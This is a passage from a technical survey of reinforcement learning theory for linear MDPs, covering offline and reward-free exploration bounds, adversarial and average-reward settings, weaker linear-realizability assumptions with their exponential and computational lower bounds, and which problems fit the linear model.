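Unrolling this along the path of π\* gives the theorem, which holds with high probability for β of order dH:

V\*_1 − V^π̂_1 ≤ 2β · Σ_h E_{π\*}[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)]

Here the average runs over the paths of the best policy, whereas in the bound for LSVI-UCB it runs over the paths of the learner's own policy, where playing that policy supplies data. So the record can lack data on every bad treatment without weakening the guarantee. In the example, the bound is 0.4 if e₁ is the best action. If e₂ were the best, the bound would be 2, which is useless because the learner can't lose more than 1.

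The record needs data in the feature directions that the best policy visits, not in the same states. Suppose the record holds at least c times as much data in every direction as K episodes of π\* would supply. The average norm is then at most √(d/(cK)), and the shortfall is at most of order

d^(3/2)H²/√(cK)

If c is constant, this takes d³H⁴/ε² episodes, the same order as LSVI-UCB. If the feature vectors that π\* visits at each step span only r dimensions, r replaces one factor of d. The learned policy can be much better than the doctors' own. For example, if they followed the best policy in a tenth of the cases and a poor one in the rest, c is still about 0.1.

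Jin, Yang and Wang also show that, for any algorithm, some linear MDP and record make the expected ratio of the shortfall to the sum of norms at least a constant, so only the factor β, of order dH, can be improved. They reduce it to H√d by splitting the record into H parts and using a different part for each step, which makes V̂_{h+1} independent of the data at step h. Each regression then has only K/H episodes, so splitting improves the bound when d is larger than H.

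### Exploring before the reward is known

A laboratory might let a robot arm explore before anyone has decided what the arm should do. In reward-free exploration, the learner first plays episodes without seeing rewards. Then, without playing again, it must be able to return a policy within ε of the best for every linear reward function it might be given. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, prove that about d²H⁵/ε² episodes are enough.

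Any policy could turn out to be the best one, so the learner needs small elliptical norms along the paths of all of them. It treats each step h separately and invents a reward for it:

- 1 at pairs where φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is above a tolerance γ²
- φᵀΛ⁻¹φ/γ² at pairs below the tolerance
- 0 at all other steps

A standard low-regret algorithm that maximises this reward explores the directions with the least data. After each round, the learner sets aside the directions that meet the tolerance. It then searches for the rest, which are harder to reach, with a looser tolerance. Round i uses about 2^i · d/γ_i² episodes.

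The directions left after i rounds are ones that no policy reaches with probability above about 2^−i. Errors there rarely matter, so the learner can let γ_i grow like 2^i. With γ_i of order 2^i·ε/(√d·H²), round i takes about

2^i · d/γ_i² = d²H⁴/(2^i ε²)

episodes. The first round dominates the sum, and repeating the procedure for H steps gives d²H⁵/ε². Once the reward arrives, the learner runs least-squares value iteration with a bonus on the stored data. Each step has data of its own, so β can again be of order H√d.

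The full bound has a second term, d^(9/2)H⁶/ε. For d = H = 10, this term is larger than the first unless ε is below about 0.0003, so the d² rate applies only when ε is very small.

### Why the tabular gap disappears

In a tabular MDP, ignoring factors of H, a learner needs about SA/ε² episodes if it knows the reward while exploring and S²A/ε² if it doesn't. A known reward lets the learner concentrate on the transitions that lead to high reward. If the reward is unknown, any function of the next state might matter, and controlling the errors for all of them at once takes about S times as many episodes.

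In a linear MDP, the reward at each step is defined by d weights. Covering all possible rewards adds about d to the logarithm in the noise bound. That logarithm already contains a term of order d for the directions of feature space, so not knowing the reward loosens the bound very little.

Knowing the reward also saves fewer episodes. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that any learner needs at least a constant times d²H²/ε² episodes in some linear MDP with d + 1 features, even if it knows the reward from the start. Their proof starts with a linear bandit whose actions are all the vectors φ of length 1, with average payoff ½ + ⟨θ, φ⟩. Each entry of θ is plus or minus a number of order √(d/K). After K tries, the learner has about K/d tries per direction, too few to be sure of the signs. The best action's average payoff is ‖θ‖ above ½, which is of order d/√K, and a learner that gets signs wrong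 loses a constant fraction of that gain. Getting within ε of the best payoff therefore takes on the order of d²/ε² tries. In the linear MDP, the unknown θ governs the transitions, so knowing the reward doesn't reveal it.

The gap between learning with and without a known reward exists for tables but not for linear MDPs, even though every finite MDP is a linear MDP with d = SA. These facts are consistent because the d² bounds describe the hardest linear MDP with d features, which can have far more than d actions. A table with d entries is easier, and a learner who knows its reward needs only about d/ε² episodes.

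The two bounds still differ by a factor of H³, and Wagenmaker and colleagues expected that both could be improved. For a single reward that the learner observes while exploring, the regret bound d√(H³K) of the later algorithms gives a bound of d²H³/ε² episodes once ε is small enough.

### Rewards that change between episodes

In another setting, the transitions stay fixed but an adversary chooses new reward weights θ_{k,h} for every episode k. The learner sees only the rewards it collects, which is called bandit feedback. Its regret is how much less total reward it earns than the best single policy in hindsight. A shop faces a similar problem when its customers' tastes change from day to day.

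LSVI-UCB can fail badly when an adversary chooses the rewards, because its choices are predictable, so a learner in this setting has to randomise. In a one-step problem with two actions, the adversary can work out which action LSVI-UCB will take in each episode, give that action reward 0 and give the other reward 1. Over K episodes LSVI-UCB earns nothing, but the rewards of the two actions add up to K, so always taking the better one would earn at least K/2.

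The expected reward of a policy π is still linear in its average features E_π[φ_h], which also determine the distribution of the next state. Stacking these H vectors gives one vector φ^π with dH entries, and stacking the reward weights of episode k gives θ_k. The expected total reward of π in episode k is then ⟨φ^π, θ_k⟩, so each episode is one round of a linear bandit whose actions are policies.

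If the learner knows the transitions, it can compute φ^π. Neu and Olkhovskaya's *Online Learning in MDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Bandit Feedback* gives an efficient algorithm for that case with regret of order √(dHK·D), where D measures how far the best policy's behaviour is from an initial policy's. If the transitions are unknown, the learner must estimate φ^π while it plays.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert, in *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, were the first to get regret of order √K in this case. Their learner keeps a finite list of policies and a probability q(π) for each. After playing π_k and collecting a total reward L_k, it estimates the weights by

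θ̂_k = M⁻¹φ^{π_k}L_k, where M = Σ_π q(π) φ^π(φ^π)ᵀ

If φ^π has no errors, this estimate is correct on average, because M⁻¹ cancels the average of φ^π(φ^π)ᵀ. The learner then makes each policy's probability grow exponentially with the sum of its estimated total reward so far and a bonus for uncertainty about φ^π.

Earlier work estimated φ^π from a regression of the transitions, which can produce negative or very large "probabilities" when data are scarce. Liu, Wei and Zimmert instead search for a valid probability distribution over states that fits the data. To make the search finite, they round the features to a grid, which produces K^(O(dHA)) states. For d = H = A = 10 and K = 1,000 episodes, that is on the order of 10^3,000, so the algorithm cannot be run. Their efficient alternative updates the action probabilities separately in each visited state, but it starts with an exploration phase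 of order K^(3/4) episodes, and its regret is of the same order.

*A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs* closed this gap in October 2026. It replaces the list of policies with a convex region that contains the vectors φ^π of all policies, and it draws target points y from that region. For each target, the learner looks for policies whose vectors average to y, as follows:

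1. Let x̂ be the average of the vectors found so far.
2. Plan for the artificial reward ⟨φ, y − x̂⟩, using least-squares value iteration with a bonus on the recorded transitions.
3. If even the best policy clearly falls short of y in the direction y − x̂, no policy can reach y. Cut that part off the region and draw new targets.
4. Otherwise add the new policy to the average and repeat, K times in all.

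If the learner finds policies for every target, it plays one of them at random. The planning step is an ordinary linear MDP problem because the artificial reward is linear in φ. The learner only needs to see the total reward of each episode.

| Method | Transitions | Computing time | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex optimisation over policies' state distributions | known | polynomial | √(dHK·D) |
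| Weights on a list of policies | unknown | exponential | √(d⁷H⁷K) |
| Separate updates in each state | unknown | polynomial | order K^(3/4) |
| Weights on a convex region (2026) | unknown | polynomial | d⁵H^(9/2)√K |

The growth with √K is optimal, but the powers of d and H are not settled. The only lower bound that carries over from fixed rewards is d√(H³K), which is smaller than the new upper bound by a factor of d⁴H³. For d = H = 10, the upper bound falls below the trivial HK only after 10^17 episodes. The proven limit on computing time is also high, at about 2 × 10^13 planning runs for the same d and H and a thousand episodes.

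The problem is easier if the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode. According to *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026), an efficient 2024 algorithm by Sherman and colleagues has √K regret after a warm-up of reward-free exploration.

### Long-run average reward

A machine in a factory doesn't restart every H steps. In the average-reward setting, the learner acts for T steps without a reset and tries to maximise the long-run average reward per step. It could get trapped in a bad state, so researchers assume that there are a number J\* and a function v\* with

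J\* + v\*(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + E[v\*(s′)]]

J\* is the best average reward, which is the same from every starting state, and v\* measures the advantage of starting in one state over another. The span sp(v\*) is the difference between the largest and smallest values of v\*. The best policy for the repairable machine is to repair it whenever it is worn. The machine then works two-thirds of the time, so J\* = 2/3, and sp(v\*) is also 2/3.

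Backups in this setting have no last step to start from, and repeating them need not converge. Discounting by a factor γ makes repeated backups converge, and (1−γ) times the optimal discounted value is within (1−γ)·sp(v\*) of J\*. For the machine with γ = 0.99, the discounted values are 66.9 when it is working and 66.2 when it is worn, and 1% of either is close to 2/3.

The large discounted values would require a large β. But adding a constant to every value changes no decision, and the two values differ by only 0.7. In general, they differ by at most 2·sp(v\*). The learner therefore clips its estimates to a range of that width, so it must know an upper bound on sp(v\*). It also subtracts the value of one fixed state before the regression and adds it back afterwards. Together, these steps make β of order d·sp(v\*), no matter how close γ is to 1.

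In 2024 Hong, Chae and colleagues placed the range by finding the lowest value over all states, which takes time proportional to the number of states S. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* instead uses the lowest value seen so far at the states the learner has visited. Whenever this threshold falls, which can happen at any step, the learner must recompute its estimates. Lowering the threshold by Δ would change the estimates in a table by at most about Δ, but in linear regression, n labels that each change by at most Δ can change a prediction by ½Δ√n. The algorithm therefore also clips each new estimate to keep it close to the previous two. The threshold never rises, so its total decrease is at most of order 1/(1−γ).

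The regret is then at most of order

T(1−γ)·sp(v\*) + 1/(1−γ) + sp(v\*)√(d³T)

for the error from discounting, the changes in the threshold, and the bonuses. Setting γ = 1 − 1/√T leaves sp(v\*)√(d³T), while the lower bound is d√(sp(v\*)·T). The computing time grows like T³d²A, without any dependence on S. For d = A = 10 and 100,000 steps, that is 10^18 operations, or about 12 days at 10^12 per second.

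When the objective is the discounted reward itself, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm with regret of order H√(d³T) + H^(7/4)√(dT log A), where H = 1/(1−γ). This bound also holds when the reward changes adversarially.

### Goals that depend on how often the learner visits each state

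Some goals aren't sums of rewards. A robot might have to visit all parts of a building as evenly as possible, or match how often an expert takes each action in each state. Both goals amount to maximizing a concave function of the probabilities μ^π_h(s,a) that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h. For even coverage the function is the entropy, and for imitation it is minus the squared distance to the expert's probabilities. The best policy may have to be random. For example, with one state, two actions and entropy as the goal, the best policy picks each action half the time, so an algorithm that always takes the action with the highest value can't find it.

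*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, from November 2026, gives the first guarantee for such goals in linear MDPs. In each episode, the learner uses the slope of the goal as a reward:

R_h(s,a) = ∂f_h/∂μ_h(s,a)

When the objective is entropy, this reward is high where the current policy rarely goes. The learner then evaluates its current policy by regression with a bonus. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηQ̂), rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, and replaces the result with a nearby policy from a class with few parameters. At the end, it chooses its final policy at random from those it played.

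To compute the slope, the learner needs μ^π_h(s,a), which depends on the unknown measure at state s. These measures are too large to learn in full. The algorithm estimates them by ridge regression, which gives 0 for every state the learner has never reached. In the billion-state example, each state under μ₁ has a true mass of 1/500,000,000, so an estimate of 0 is almost exactly right for any one state, even though the errors over all states add up to nearly 1. The theorem requires the slope at a pair to depend only on that pair's probability, so errors at other pairs don't affect the slope.

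Suppose the slope never exceeds G and changes by at most L per unit of probability. If the policy class has at most about d² parameters, the number of episodes is of order

H⁴(G²d³ + L²d⁸)/ε²

The learned policy can also fall short by an amount that depends on how well the policy class approximates the updates. An ordinary reward has L = 0 and G = 1, which gives a bound of d³H⁴/ε², the same as for LSVI-UCB. Entropy has infinite slope at probability 0, so the algorithm adds a small τ to each probability, and L is 1/τ. With τ = 0.01 and d = H = 10, the bound is about 10^16/ε² episodes.

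## Weaker linear assumptions and where they fail

Every guarantee so far assumes linear transitions, but the proofs use less. Planning with a simulator needs linear backups only for functions of the form max_a φ(s,a)ᵀw, and LSVI-UCB needs them only for such functions with a bonus and a cap. Some weaker assumptions are enough, but others leave the learner needing exponentially many samples or an impractical amount of computation.

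### The assumptions in order of strength

The weakest assumption is that Q\* is linear in φ at every step, which puts no condition on the values of other policies. Assuming that Q^π is linear for every policy π is stronger, because the optimal policy is one of them. Bellman completeness is also stronger than linear Q\*, because it ensures that value iteration starting from 0 produces a linear function at every step. A linear MDP satisfies all three assumptions.

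Bellman completeness and linear Q^π do not imply each other. Consider a cart at a position x between −1 and 1 on a track. At each step it collects a reward of (1 + x)/2, pushes left (a = −1) or right (a = 1), and moves to x′ = (x + a)/2. Its features are φ = (1, x, a). For any weights (w₀, w₁, w₂), the better action at the next step contributes |w₂|, so the backup is

(1 + x)/2 + w₀ + |w₂| + w₁(x + a)/2

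This is again linear in φ, so the cart is Bellman complete with d = 3. Its inherent Bellman error, the largest amount by which completeness fails, is 0. But the cart can reach infinitely many positions, each with certainty from some state-action pair. Its transitions therefore have infinite rank, and no finite-dimensional feature map makes it a linear MDP. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* also proves, using its chain of states, that an MDP can be Bellman complete without being a linear MDP.

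Some policies for the cart also have values that are not linear. One such policy pushes right from positions of ½ or more and left from all others. At step H−2, the value of pushing right jumps by ½ as x passes 0, because beyond that point the cart lands at ½ or more and the policy pushes right again.

*Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the opposite kind, in which every Q^π is linear. Much as in the earlier example, two actions share a feature vector but lead to different states. If a linear function gives those states different values, its backup assigns two values to the same feature vector, so the backup is not linear.

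Another drawback of Bellman completeness, which Ke and colleagues stress, is that adding a feature can destroy it. If we add x² to the cart's features, the backup of x² is (x + a)²/4, which contains the product xa, and xa is not a feature. The other assumptions still hold after any addition, because the new feature can have a weight or measure of 0.

In the table, "polynomial" means polynomial in d, H and 1/ε, and "exponential" means exponential in d, H or the smaller of the two. The gap is Δ_min, the smallest nonzero loss from a wrong action. The entries reflect what was known at the end of 2026. Computing times with a simulator exclude the time spent searching for a good design.

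| Assumption | Samples, simulator | Computing time, simulator | Samples, online | Computing time, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* linear, many actions | exponential | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Q\* linear, many actions, constant gap | polynomial | polynomial | exponential | exponential |
| Q\* and V\* linear, few actions | polynomial | not polynomial unless NP = RP | polynomial if all features are known in advance | not polynomial unless NP = RP |
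| Q^π linear for every policy | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | open; polynomial for deterministic transitions |
| Bellman completeness | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | open; polynomial for deterministic transitions or few actions |
| Linear MDP | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

### One reward among half a billion states

The exponential lower bounds all use the fact that about e^(dδ²/8) unit vectors fit in d dimensions if their pairwise inner products can be as large as δ, whereas at most d can be exactly orthogonal.

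Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use these vectors to hide a reward in a binary tree with H levels. Two actions lead from each state to the two states below it. Exactly one of the 2^(H−1) states on the last level pays a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. With H = 30, the last level has 537 million states. For δ = 0.1, about 16,000 dimensions hold a separate vector for each of them. The argument then goes as follows:

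1. Give every state on a level its own vector. Let φ(s,a) be the vector of the state that a leads to, or of s itself on the last level.
2. Take any policy π. On each level, Q^π equals 1 for at most one of these vectors, the one on the path to the reward, and 0 for all others.
3. Use that vector as the weight vector w_h, or 0 if there is none. Then φᵀw_h is 1 where Q^π is 1 and between −δ and δ everywhere else. Every Q^π is therefore linear up to an error of δ.
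4. Suppose an episode ends in state i without a reward. If the reward were in another state j, the linear prediction for i would be the inner product of v_i and v_j, which is within δ of 0. The observation is therefore compatible with every j except i.

A thousand episodes rule out a thousand of the 537 million states. Du and colleagues prove that any algorithm that finds a policy within ½ of the best policy's value with probability 0.9 needs on the order of min{2^H, e^(dδ²/16)} episodes. The bound holds with two actions and deterministic transitions, even if the learner knows the transitions. A large gap in value between the best action and the other one does not make the problem easier either, since a wrong action on the path to the reward already loses the full reward of 1.

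The bound applies only when the error δ is at least of order √(H/d). With a simulator, planners for nearly linear Q^π can come within order √d·δ of the best policy using polynomially many calls. The two results are compatible because the planners' guarantee is trivial when δ is this large. In the example, √d·δ is about 12.6, while no policy can lose more than 1.

Step 4 fails when the functions are exactly linear, because d observations in linearly independent directions determine w_h. Wen and Van Roy give an algorithm that makes suboptimal choices at most d times when rewards and transitions are deterministic and Q\* is exactly linear. A lower bound for exactly linear Q\* therefore needs randomness in the rewards or transitions.

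### Hard problems with an exactly linear Q\*

Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, construct such a problem. Take m unit vectors in d dimensions with inner products between −1/6 and 1/6. The list can have e^(d/288) vectors, which is about a billion for d = 6,000. There is one state and one action for each vector, and an extra state in which the game is over. The learner starts in a random state and does not know which action, a\*, is the good one. Write v\* for its vector. In state i, with p = ⟨v_i, v_j⟩ + 1/3:

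- An action j other than a\* and i pays −p/3. The game moves to state j with probability p and otherwise ends.
- The action a\* pays p, computed with v_j = v\*, and ends the game.
- Action i pays 1/8 and ends the game.

The best policy plays a\* immediately, unless it starts in the state of a\* itself, where it takes the 1/8. From any other state j the optimal value is therefore ⟨v_j, v\*⟩ + 1/3, and for an ordinary action

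Q\*(i,j) = −p/3 + p(⟨v_j, v\*⟩ + 1/3) = p⟨v_j, v\*⟩

The negative reward cancels the constant 1/3, leaving the inner product of the known vector p·v_j and the unknown v\*. The formula also gives the correct value, p, when j = a\*. One more coordinate handles the fixed reward of 1/8 and the terminal state, so Q\* is exactly linear with d + 1 features.

The rewards and transition probabilities of the ordinary actions do not depend on a\*, so trying one rules out only that action, even though Q\* is linear. The only other information about a\* comes at step H, where the reward equals the linear function and reveals inner products with v\*. But an episode continues with probability at most ½ at each step, so with H = 31 at most about one episode in a billion gets that far.

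Wang and colleagues conclude that any online algorithm needs at least 2^(c·min(d,H)) samples, for some constant c, to come within 0.05 of the best policy with probability above 0.1. Every wrong action is worse than the best one by a constant gap of at least 1/24. The problem is far from a linear MDP because almost every action leads to its own state and the transitions have rank about m.

A simulator makes this problem easy, because the learner can start directly at step H and measure the inner products. Du and colleagues show that a simulator and a constant gap are enough in general. The learner fits the last step until its errors are below half the gap, which makes its greedy action exactly optimal. It then starts at step H−1 and plays the optimal action at step H, which gives unbiased labels for Q\* at step H−1. It repeats this for each earlier step, and errors do not build up because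 every label comes from optimal play. The exponential advantage of a simulator here is remarkable because in tabular problems a simulator saves almost no samples.

The construction by Weisz and colleagues is hard even with a simulator. Its gap is exponentially small at the last step, which has the only random rewards, and grows by a constant factor with each step back towards the start. Measurements at the last step are therefore useless, even though the first action matters a great deal. Any planner needs at least min(e^(cd), c·2^H) simulator calls for some constant c > 0.

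Both constructions use exponentially many actions. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, report that later constructions need only polynomially many actions if the learner sees features only at the states it samples. The planner TensorPlan needs only polynomially many samples when the number of actions is a small constant and V\* is also linear.

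### Enough samples but too much computation

A problem that can be solved with few samples may still take too much computation. Suppose that Q\* and V\* are both linear and the transitions are deterministic. If the rewards are also deterministic, finding the best policy takes time of order dH. Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan proved in 2022 that with random rewards, even with only two actions, no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless NP = RP. That equality would give fast randomised algorithms for thousands of problems widely believed to be hard.

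One of those problems is 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses with three variables each, and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. The 2022 proof turns a formula into an MDP:

1. A state contains an assignment w of 0 or 1 to each variable, and the actions flip variables.
2. The learner receives a reward only at the end. Its chance of getting one falls with the number of flips and with the distance between w and a hidden satisfying assignment w\*.
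3. That distance is Σ_i (w_i + w\*_i − 2w_iw\*_i), which is linear in w with unknown coefficients. A low-degree polynomial in the distance is linear in products of a few entries of w, so the optimal values are linear in known features.
4. A learner that collects a large reward can be used to solve the formula. Any other learner sees almost only zeros.

In the 2022 version, the learner starts to get useful information from the rewards after quasi-polynomially many episodes (a number that grows slightly faster than any polynomial). Kane and colleagues strengthened the result in 2023 by dividing the game into rounds, forcing the learner to flip variables in unsatisfied clauses, and making the final reward exponentially unlikely.

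Their result uses three actions and assumes that no randomised algorithm solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The computing time is then at least exponential in min(d, H)^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Known algorithms take time exponential in min(d, √H), so this lower bound is close to what is achievable.

### When the values of every policy are linear

If Q^π is linear for every policy π, the learner can avoid Bellman backups. It starts from a given state-action pair (s,a), follows π to the end of the episode, and uses the total reward as a regression label. The average label is Q^π(s,a), which is linear. With a simulator, the learner can collect these labels at the state-action pairs in a design, fit the weights, switch to the greedy policy for the fitted Q-function, and repeat. This method, approximate policy iteration, needs polynomially many samples and polynomial time.

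The requirement that every policy have linear values is essential. Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability*, assume linear values only for a given set of policies, and ask for a policy within ε of the best in that set. If the set consists of the policies that are greedy with respect to some linear function of a second feature map, the problem is NP-hard for ε ≤ 0.05, even with a simulator. For softmax policies, which choose better-rated actions with higher probability, the time required is exponential in roughly d^(1/3), under the same assumption about 3-SAT as before. Policy iteration doesn't avoid this difficulty, because a greedy update can produce a policy outside the set, whose values need not be linear.

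In the online setting, labels go out of date because a total reward collected under an old policy is a sample of that policy's Q^π, and the learner can't return to the same state to collect a new one. Weisz, György and Szepesvári showed in 2023 that polynomially many episodes are still enough. Their learner skips states where the choice of action hardly matters, but there is no known fast method for finding those states. In 2025 Mhammedi replaced the search with calls to a subroutine that finds the best classifier when some mistakes are penalized more than others. Ke and colleagues point out that the problem this subroutine solves can itself be NP-hard.

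They solve the problem for deterministic transitions, with random rewards and starting states. Their learner calls a state well explored if the elliptical norm of every action there is below a threshold. In such states it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and elsewhere it takes an action whose norm is above the threshold. After each episode, it finds the last step at which the chosen action's norm was above the threshold. It records that state-action pair with the total reward from that step on, and discards the rest of the episode's data.

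All later states in that episode were well explored, and the learner never changes its choices in such states again. Because the transitions are deterministic, the same action always leads along the same path, so the label stays valid. With random transitions, the same action could next time lead to a state where the policy is still changing. The regret is of order dH³√K, which is the best possible order in one-step problems.

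A fixed record of complete episodes is also enough under stronger conditions on the data. In Zheng (2026), *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability*, the learner makes a single backward pass with one regression per step. To label a recorded state-action pair, it follows the rest of the episode and compares the highest and lowest fitted action values in each later state. If they differ by less than twice the uncertainty W, the choice of action hardly matters, and the learner includes the recorded reward in the label. At the first state where they differ by more, it stops and adds the highest fitted value minus W in place of the remaining rewards.

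That number lies between the true lowest and highest action values in the state, so some random mixture of two actions earns this amount on average. The labels are therefore unbiased returns of a real policy, and its action-value function is linear. The learner never has to compute this policy. The number of episodes grows like 1/ε², and the running time is polynomial. However, the record must cover every policy, meaning that no policy visits any set of state-action pairs more than C times as often as the record does. In a linear MDP, the record only needs to cover the feature directions of the best policy.

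### Why Bellman completeness rules out a bonus

With a simulator, least-squares value iteration works under Bellman completeness as it does in a linear MDP, as long as the learner does not clip its value estimates. The estimates are then maxima of linear functions, and completeness guarantees that their backups are linear. To explore online, LSVI-UCB adds a bonus to the estimates and caps them, and completeness does not guarantee linear backups after either change.

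Suppose the cart's Λ is diagonal with entries 100, 4 and 100. The elliptical norm at position x is then √(0.02 + x²/4) for both actions. Pushing right from −1, 0 and 1 moves the cart to 0, ½ and 1, where the norm is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.52. If the backup of the bonus were linear in φ, its value at x = 0 would be the average of its values at −1 and 1, which is 0.33. The actual value is 0.29, so the backup is not linear in φ.

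Some weaker linear assumptions allow the Bellman backup of an estimated value function to be nonlinear in the features. No weights then fit the backup exactly, so the regression has a bias that more data can't remove, and the regressions at earlier steps can amplify it exponentially. This can't happen in a linear MDP, because the backup of every bounded function is linear in the features.

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* avoids the bonus. At each step h, its algorithm, ELEANOR, shifts the least-squares weights by a vector ξ_h whose length √(ξ_hᵀΛ_hξ_h) is bounded. It chooses the shifts for all H steps together to maximize the estimated value of the starting state. Every estimate stays linear. The estimates at later states may be too low, but the regret proof requires optimism only at the starting state.

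With rewards of at most 1 per step and an inherent Bellman error of I, the regret is at most of order

dH²√K + H√d·I·K

When I = 0, this regret bound is smaller than that of LSVI-UCB by a factor of √d, even in linear MDPs, because a cover of the linear functions needs only d dimensions instead of d². The second term comes from imperfect features. For d = 100, H = 10 and I = 0.001, it is about 0.1 per episode. If a single reward may be as large as the total reward of an episode, neither term can be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

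ELEANOR is therefore sample-efficient, but it has no known fast implementation. The search over all the shifts is not convex, because the weights at step h depend on those at step h+1 through a maximum over actions at every recorded state.

### Efficient algorithms for special cases

Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, describe the general question as open: whether polynomial samples and polynomial time are possible together under Bellman completeness. Their paper dates from July 2026, and no later work appears to have settled it. Efficient algorithms exist under extra conditions:

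- **Reachable directions.** An algorithm from 2020 called FRANCIS works if policies can reach every direction of feature space.
- **Few actions.** Golowich and Moitra's 2024 algorithm handles random transitions, but its running time is exponential in the number of actions. It also requires a bound on the weights of action-value functions, which Bellman completeness does not provide.
- **Deterministic transitions.** An algorithm by Wu and colleagues must repeatedly maximise a linear function over the features of *all* state-action pairs. Mhammedi and colleagues only need to find the best action in a given state, as LSVI-UCB does.

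The method of Mhammedi and colleagues first finds, one step at a time, the directions of feature space that policies can reach. To search for a new direction θ at step h, the learner sets an artificial reward of φᵀθ or −φᵀθ at that step and 0 before it, then plans for this reward by regression. Because the transitions are deterministic and the learner knows the artificial reward, the labels contain no noise, so the regression is exact wherever the data span the features. If the resulting policy reaches features outside the span of the known directions often enough, the learner adds a new direction, which can happen at most d times.

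Random starting states become unlikely to produce new directions as more of them are sampled. After n independent draws from any distribution on d-dimensional vectors, the next draw lies outside their span with probability at most d/(n + 1). For the robot arm's 120 features, this probability is below 1% after 12,000 draws.

The learner uses the real, noisy rewards only after this. It estimates the weight vector of each one-step reward, which has length at most √d, and plans as if the estimates were exact. It never has to fit the weights of a whole action-value function to noisy data, so it does not need the bound that Golowich and Moitra require.

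The cart on the track meets all the conditions of this algorithm. It has two actions, deterministic transitions and linear rewards. The algorithm can learn it in polynomial time with three features, even though its transitions have infinite rank. Linear transitions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for efficient learning.

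## Which problems fit the model

The 1,000-state example needs only two features, but each of its actions can lead to many states. In many familiar problems an action leads to only a few states, so the number of features, d, has to be large.

### Few next states require many features

Lee and Oh (2024), in *Demystifying Linear MDPs and Novel Dynamics Aggregation Framework*, prove a lower bound on d for any MDP with finitely many states. Let U be the largest number of next states that a single state-action pair can lead to, and assume that every state can follow some pair. Then

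d ≥ S/U, rounded down

The proof picks rows of the transition matrix P_h one after another:

1. Pick any state-action pair. Its row is positive in at most U columns. Call those states covered.
2. If some state is not yet covered, pick a pair that leads to it and add that pair's next states to the covered ones.
3. The new row is positive in a column where all earlier rows are 0, so it is not a linear combination of them.
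4. Each pick covers at most U new states, so covering all S states takes at least S/U picks.

The picked rows are linearly independent, so P_h has rank at least S/U, and d can't be smaller than the rank.

Lee and Oh illustrate the proof with nine states, one action and U = 3, where the bound gives d ≥ 3. Picking rows until every state is covered gives five independent rows, and the matrix has rank 8. A problem can therefore need well over S/U features.

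In a gridworld, a standard test problem, an agent moves between the cells of a grid. One move can end in up to U = 5 cells, the current cell and its four neighbours, so a grid of 100 by 100 cells needs d ≥ S/U = 2,000 features. With episodes of 200 steps, the best possible order of regret for linear MDPs, d√(H³K), falls below the trivial bound HK only after d²H = 8 × 10⁸ episodes. With five actions, the best tabular algorithm needs about SAH = 10⁷ episodes. If every move succeeds with certainty, U = 1 and the transitions need exactly S = 10,000 features.

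Board games fit the model even less well. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, and after the learner's move the opponent has at most 361 replies, so d is at least 10^167. The regret bounds for linear MDPs still don't depend explicitly on S, but in these problems d grows with S.

The model suits problems in which one action can lead to a large share of all states. Suppose an online shop's state is a description of the current visitor, and each offer changes the probability that the next visitor comes from each of three broad groups of customers. There may be millions of possible visitors, but three measures, one for each group, describe all the transitions.

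For problems with small U, Lee and Oh propose an alternative called dynamics aggregation, which uses repeated structure. The learner must know in advance how to divide the states into blocks and which blocks behave alike. It then learns one linear model with d_ψ features for each of N types of block, and its regret is of order √(d_ψ³H³NT) instead of √(d³H³T). Their example is RiverSwim, in which an agent swims left or right along a row of states with a current. With 100 states, the ordinary linear model needs d = 100, but all the states except the two ends behave alike, so N = 3 and d_ψ is at most 3. The bound shrinks by a factor of about 110. In simulations with 8 to 20 states, their algorithm found the best policy sooner than LSVI-UCB, especially when more blocks repeated.

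Other problems fit a different linear model, the linear mixture MDP. A warehouse that holds up to 9,999 units and has a daily demand of 0 to 50 has U = 51, so a linear MDP needs at least 196 features. But tomorrow's stock is a known function of today's stock, the order and the demand. If demand is independent from day to day, only its 51 probabilities are unknown, so the warehouse is a linear mixture MDP with d = 51. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* shows that the learner doesn't need to explore. Once it sees a day's demand, it can calculate what any other order would have earned, so it can estimate the demand probabilities and act on them directly. If demand takes X values, the learner's regret is of order H²X√K, regardless of the size of the warehouse.

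### When the transitions are only nearly linear

Lee and Oh's bound depends on transition probabilities that are exactly zero. If the agent in the gridworld has a 1% chance of landing on a random cell, U equals S and the bound drops to d ≥ 1, although the problem has hardly changed. One could also ask for a good approximation instead of an exact fit.

Jin and colleagues define approximate linearity by a number ζ, the misspecification. An MDP is ζ-approximately linear if there are measures μ_h and weights θ_h such that, for every state-action pair and every set B of next states,

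|P_h(B|s,a) − ⟨φ(s,a), μ_h(B)⟩| ≤ ζ and |r_h(s,a) − ⟨φ(s,a), θ_h⟩| ≤ ζ

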